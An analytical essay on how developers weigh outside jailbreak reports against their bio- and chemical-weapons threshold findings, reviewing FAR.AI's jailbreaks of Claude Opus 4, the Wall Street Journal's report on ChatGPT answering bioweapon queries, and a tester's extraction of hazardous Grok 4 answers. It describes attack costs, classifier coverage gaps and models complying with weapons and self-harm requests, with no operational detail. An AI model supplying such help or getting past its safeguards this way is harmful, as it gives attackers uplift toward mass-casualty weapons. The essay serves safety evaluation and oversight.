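The developers have published partial answers to these criticisms, though not as direct replies to Stein-Perlman. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good score doesn't establish that it has. It bases its findings on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. This explains how o3 could beat experts on a test and still be below the threshold, but outsiders can't check a holistic judgment. In its report on Claude 4, which Ho and Berg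 quote, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay defended the companies' very high pass marks. He argued that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so models look more useful in tests than they are in practice. That is plausible, and it would explain why novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gained so little from models that did well in tests. But he didn't understand why Anthropic would then consider Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 safe.

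Some of this criticism matters less now that companies treat more of their models as above the lower threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*. The criticism still applies to smaller models, to companies that say little about their tests, and to findings that a model is below the higher threshold.

### How much a report should count

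OpenAI's procedures treat doubtful evidence mainly as a reason to investigate. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, can request a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. Retesting is a good response to an expert's grade because the developer can check things the grade leaves open, such as whether novices could use the answer and what they could have found without it. But the developer then decides whether its own earlier finding was wrong.

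Others would presume that the model is over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay proposed that a model that passes a given ability test should automatically count as able to help with an attack, especially since nobody can guarantee that it will resist jailbreaks. Developers already presume something similar when their own tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Ignoring the same amount of doubt because an outsider raised it would be inconsistent.

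One reason to give a report little weight is that most transcripts don't test uplift, as the companies usually reply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that misuse of a model on the company's own servers has relatively low stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. The second argument is less convincing for a contagious pathogen, since the first successful attack might be a large one, and it doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded.

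The choice between these positions depends on the probability that the model is over the threshold and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose leaving a dangerous model without stronger safeguards would be four times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. Adding them is then worthwhile once the probability exceeds 20%. In the worked example, the 14% chance after the expert grade would justify a retest, and the 44% chance after the novice trial would justify stronger safeguards during the retest. If the first mistake were nine times as bad, the cut-off would be 10%, and the reader would have been undecided even before seeing the report. Someone who expects a biological attack to kill millions will therefore favour a presumption on evidence that others consider weak.

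### Whether anything requires a developer to look again

If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. An accurate jailbroken answer from a model over the High threshold should meet that standard. OpenAI makes a looser promise about capability, which is to monitor new ways of getting more out of models and reassess its tests "as needed".

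Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also treats a notification from the press or a regulator as one way to detect a possible safety incident. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an incident, how severe it is, and whether the law requires OpenAI to report it. A newsroom that sends OpenAI its transcript can therefore expect staff to review it as a possible incident, but not necessarily to make a new threshold determination.

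The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a general duty, at least as OpenAI describes following it. OpenAI says it will update its published risk report for a model the Act covers if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that add risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is necessary.

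An outside expert's grade does not fit this scheme well. OpenAI considers the six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, but a good transcript may reveal an ability that the model had all along. The grade could still count as reasonable grounds under the general rule, though it is mostly up to OpenAI to make that initial decision.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) appears to require less. OpenAI says it complies by publishing its framework and transparency reports on its models, reporting critical safety incidents, and reviewing the framework at least once a year. It doesn't describe any duty to repeat a threshold determination when an outsider publishes a test. OpenAI summarises the Act's catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a transcript alone would be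 a warning about such a risk rather than an example of one.

In May 2026, Anthropic refined how it updates its assessments of individual models' risks between scheduled risk reports, which it had expected to publish every three to six months. A month earlier, it had authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of those reports. The Trust could therefore have people who don't work for Anthropic examine a disputed finding.

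OpenAI has meanwhile added more internal checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on the same day as the GAO's findings, OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The model's stage of development triggers these reviews, not outside evidence. But OpenAI has shown that it can revise a finding quickly. In August it said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and by 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

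A graded transcript from one company's model could also become part of the case for weaker safeguards at another. If another developer releases a model over a High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

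## Three disputes between outside testers and developers

Until May 2025, the leading AI companies argued that their models did not have dangerous abilities. By August, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards would prevent this. The disputes over Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 concern models released between May and August. None of the three outside reports included a full expert grade, but this mattered much more in some disputes than in others.

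### Claude Opus 4 and the footnote

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had never used before, because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One internal team had tested several versions of the model and reported the highest score any of them achieved, and another team had criticised the findings. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), several outside testers had also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

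Shortly after Opus 4 was released, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, announced that it had got instructions for a chemical weapon out of the model in about six hours. An Anthropic employee who replied online did not deny that the model had complied.

The quality of the instructions was less certain. FAR.AI relied on other AI models to assess them, and automated graders tend to overrate answers that are specific and confident. Online commenters raised doubts about the chemistry. One thought the timetable allowed far too long for a simple step and nobody could just order the necessary materials. Another asked whether someone following the instructions would get a working weapon, a failed or dangerous reaction, or a visit from the police. These were quick reactions, so they do not show that the instructions were wrong. A chemist's blind score for each stage would have been better evidence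 than the AI models' verdicts or the commenters' doubts.

Anthropic's objection concerned the scope of its claim. The main text of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against all four kinds of weapon, but a footnote limits the new classifiers to biological weapons for now. The company said it believed these accounted for the vast majority of the risk. FAR.AI later apologised for the confusion and said it had missed the footnote when it wrote its announcement. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had added the limit after the first reports of jailbreaks, but found it in the earliest archived copies of the page.

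The objection is correct about the classifiers. Because they did not cover chemical weapons, FAR.AI's result was evidence about an older, weaker protection rather than about how well the classifiers worked. That protection was the training to refuse dangerous requests, which Anthropic also gave its earlier models.

But the footnote also showed that the threshold covered all four kinds of weapon, while the classifiers covered only one. If Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical weapon, it was over the threshold, and the strongest new safeguard would not have blocked that help. If an expert had found that the instructions were accurate and went beyond the baseline, it would have been harder to justify leaving chemical weapons out of the classifiers. The AI models' verdicts were too weak to establish either point.

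Anthropic's evidence that its classifiers were robust came largely from chemistry. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. FAR.AI's six hours are not comparable to those 50, because FAR.AI faced no chemical classifier. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge and might be less robust.

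The challenge also gives some indication of how good jailbroken answers were. Anthropic scored them with a rubric that counted details a model without safeguards would frequently give. Jailbroken answers that reached the pass mark averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, against 7.0 for the model without safeguards, and they scored lower on seven of the eight. Anthropic acknowledged that testers had moved on as soon as they passed, so some could probably have done better. But the testers also had feedback from the rubric, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of it. A real attacker would have no grader to confirm which answer was right.

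Anthropic had something closer to an expert grade for biological weapons. It asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They were split into three equal groups. One had only internet search, one had an unrestricted model, and one had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Staff with extensive biosecurity experience scored the plans against a rubric written beforehand. The unrestricted group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it got three days because of technical problems and the others got two.

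The trial is stronger evidence than a transcript, but with eight people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned against assuming that all jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness as much as this one did.

FAR.AI's later work is more relevant to the safeguard claim. The organisation said that it had also bypassed the biological filters, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours, and had reported the flaw. Anthropic patched it. The finding is evidence that skilled people could beat the classifiers, which Anthropic had already conceded. The company expected effective and publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. FAR.AI did not know how many similar flaws remained, so its finding does not show whether that estimate was right.

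Anthropic based the estimate's importance on the assumption that non-expert attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, access for one day in five would interrupt them badly. The interruptions would matter less if attackers could save their questions for the days when a jailbreak worked, or get a whole plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic acknowledged it was uncertain about the second possibility. Sceptics in the online discussion added that ten hours spent on a jailbreak would be a small part of any serious weapons project. The reply was that finding a jailbreak takes many attempts, and monitoring can catch people making them.

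Some accurate answers would not contradict Anthropic's claim. The company's announcement excluded easily found single facts and jailbreaks that work on only a few requests. In its tests before release, the classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions in a demanding virology test and every question in Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack. The company had not expected to block the whole virology test, because the test left out clearly hazardous material. A tester who got a correct answer to a hard virology question might therefore have seen the safeguards working as Anthropic intended.

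None of this contradicted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 might be over the threshold. FAR.AI's chemical result was fair evidence that Opus 4's ordinary refusals could fail but weak evidence about whether its help was dangerous.

### GPT-5 and the Journal's unnamed sources

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on real users rather than testers. It found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The Journal's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

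The Journal also reported that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 confirms the rating but gives a more cautious reason for it. The company said it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, and activating the associated safeguards, as a precaution. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

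So OpenAI's position was much like Anthropic's on Opus 4. FAR.AI tested GPT-5's new safeguards for OpenAI before release. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the new safeguards protected against weapons misuse better than those on earlier models such as o3, but testers still bypassed all the real-time safeguards. OpenAI fixed the flaw before releasing GPT-5.

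The Journal's account of what happened afterwards is harder to check. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, the Journal reported that the safeguards blocked most of the requests but some users received step-by-step answers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Staff reportedly thought even high-school biology students could follow some of the guides.

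The experts were commenting on accuracy, and the staff on how easy the text was to follow. Neither comment addressed completeness or uplift. In one reported case of extremists using a chatbot, Pearl thought that a reputable book would probably have served them just as well. It would help to know how many experts reviewed the exchanges, whether they worked independently, and what share of the answers "some" represents.

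Some of the reviewed answers may also have come from models other than GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but the Journal's users were writing throughout the summer, and ChatGPT ran several models of differing strength even after the release. An accurate answer from another model would be evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards but not about GPT-5's rating.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. If so, many of the accurate answers may be irrelevant to the High threshold, which concerns severe harm from biological and chemical weapons. A correct answer about poisoning one person could be deadly, and a serious failure of the company's refusals, without showing that the model could help a novice make such a weapon.

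The most disputed part of the story is OpenAI's reported downgrade of GPT-5's risk rating. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported that employees kept finding problematic responses after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Pearl and Business Today do not mention the downgrade. The Decoder does not explain what the new rating was, whether it applied to every version of GPT-5, or whether OpenAI removed any safeguards as a result.

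| Claim in the Journal's report | Who supports it | OpenAI's documents or reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 | The Journal | Confirmed for gpt-5-thinking, as a precaution |
| Hundreds of users asked about poisons and biological weapons | The Journal | OpenAI said that most of the queries concerned poisons |
| Experts judged some answers "deadly accurate" | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | No specific reply in the published accounts |
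| High-school students could follow some guides | Unnamed staff | No specific reply in the published accounts |
| OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn | The Journal, as summarised by The Decoder | The system card records only the High rating |
| OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities | The Journal | OpenAI said that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement |

A downgrade would not be improper in itself, because a company that rates a model High for lack of evidence may later gather that evidence and find the model safer than it feared. Anthropic openly reserved the right to remove its new protections from Opus 4 on the same grounds. The problematic responses that staff kept finding do not prove the lower rating wrong either, since a model well below the threshold can still comply with a bad request.

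After the downgrade, however, the experts' verdict would be modest evidence against OpenAI's rating rather than evidence against its safeguards. OpenAI would then have had good reason to find out whether novices could have done as well with a search engine, and to publish the result.

According to The Decoder, executives reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, because refusals might block health researchers. That is a real drawback, but it affects only the choice of safeguards and is no reason to think the model is less capable.

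OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The company did find these users and close their accounts, which supports part of that reply, but the bans do not show that it acted before the users got what they wanted. The reviewers could only have seen exchanges that the company noticed. The Journal's report is therefore reasonable evidence that some requests got through, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 can help a novice make a weapon until somebody publishes the graders' scores.

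### Grok 4 and a report with no grader

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Over the next two days, an anonymous tester put hazardous requests to it and then published extracts on an online forum. They reported answers on seven subjects, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, illegal drugs and self-harm. The tester said that none of this had taken a sophisticated jailbreak, and withheld the operational details.

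No expert reviewed the extracts. The tester said Grok 4 could give "expert-level guidance", but this was an impression. The tester also said they had no interest in the content of dangerous instructions and had not tested advanced biological weapons capabilities, and they thought the nuclear answer was obviously not very actionable. The report provides almost no evidence about the answers' accuracy, completeness or uplift.

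It is much stronger evidence of compliance. At the time, however, xAI had not published any claim that the report contradicted. The company added some simple filters by 15 July, but the tester said these did not stop the methods in the report. The tester spoke briefly with one of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further changes.

In August, xAI published a risk framework and a model card. The company said that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and that its case for the model's safety therefore rested on safeguards. It reported that, even without filters, the model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when a tester used a jailbreak. The framework required the model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted requests.

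This choice of argument made expert grading nearly unnecessary. If xAI had claimed that Grok 4 knew too little to be dangerous, it could have dismissed the extracts because nobody had checked them. But xAI claimed that the model refuses hazardous requests, and a wrong answer counts against that claim as much as a right one. Expert grading would still matter for judging how much harm the failure could do.

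Selective reporting can't easily explain the result. Suppose the tester had sent 50 requests and published only the seven that worked. If the model answered each request independently with a 1% probability, fewer than one in a million such tests would produce seven or more successes. The answers were probably not independent, because a model that answers one request may be more likely to answer similar ones, so the true probability would be higher. Still, a 1% rate is very hard to reconcile with what the tester published.

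The timing gives xAI a better defence. The tester worked in July, and xAI published its figures in August, after changing its safeguards. The July report is therefore good evidence about Grok 4 as released, but only indirect evidence against the August figures. Stein-Perlman challenged those figures more directly, writing at the end of August that Grok 4 still did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. Soon afterwards, it did refuse requests of that kind.

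Stein-Perlman considered xAI's claims dubious but allowed that the safeguards might be deliberately narrow and effective within their limits. A company's test set can also make its model look safer than it is. If most of the harmful requests openly declare a wish to hurt people, a model could refuse nearly all of them and still answer a plainly worded technical question. xAI had published no results from outsiders trying to break the safeguards, so readers could not tell how Grok 4 would respond to a persistent user. xAI's own figures also varied with the test, and the model answered 14% of requests in AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents.

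Several commenters on the tester's report objected that the answers hardly mattered. One asked people to stop confusing the causes of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) with "brand safety", the avoidance of ugly or embarrassing output. This commenter thought that a system's danger depends mainly on its capability, and that training it to refuse does very little to prevent a future system from taking power. The commenter also doubted that these instructions would seriously harm anyone, and thought it good that a model answered a question straightforwardly.

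The tester mostly agreed about existential risk, and said the strongest concern was how easily a person in crisis could get self-harm instructions. For self-harm, as in the Mother Jones conversation, whether the reply encourages the user matters more than uplift.

Others answered that the report mattered as evidence about the company. If xAI said that refusals kept Grok 4's abilities from being misused, and the refusals did not work, it had failed at a fairly basic precaution or did not understand its own product. Either would be a reason to worry about later, more capable models. This argument holds even if the July answers were inaccurate and added no danger at the time.

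Stein-Perlman thinks misuse through a company's servers is a relatively small problem because a developer need only ensure that its model adds nothing to what attackers can already get from downloadable models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards. By this standard, Grok 4's answers added little if another model would have given the same help. But a poorly protected model can also raise the baseline against which every other model is judged, because attackers can use whichever system has the weakest safeguards.

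In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI has since estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across the models. FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak for either of the latter two below an estimated $14,000.
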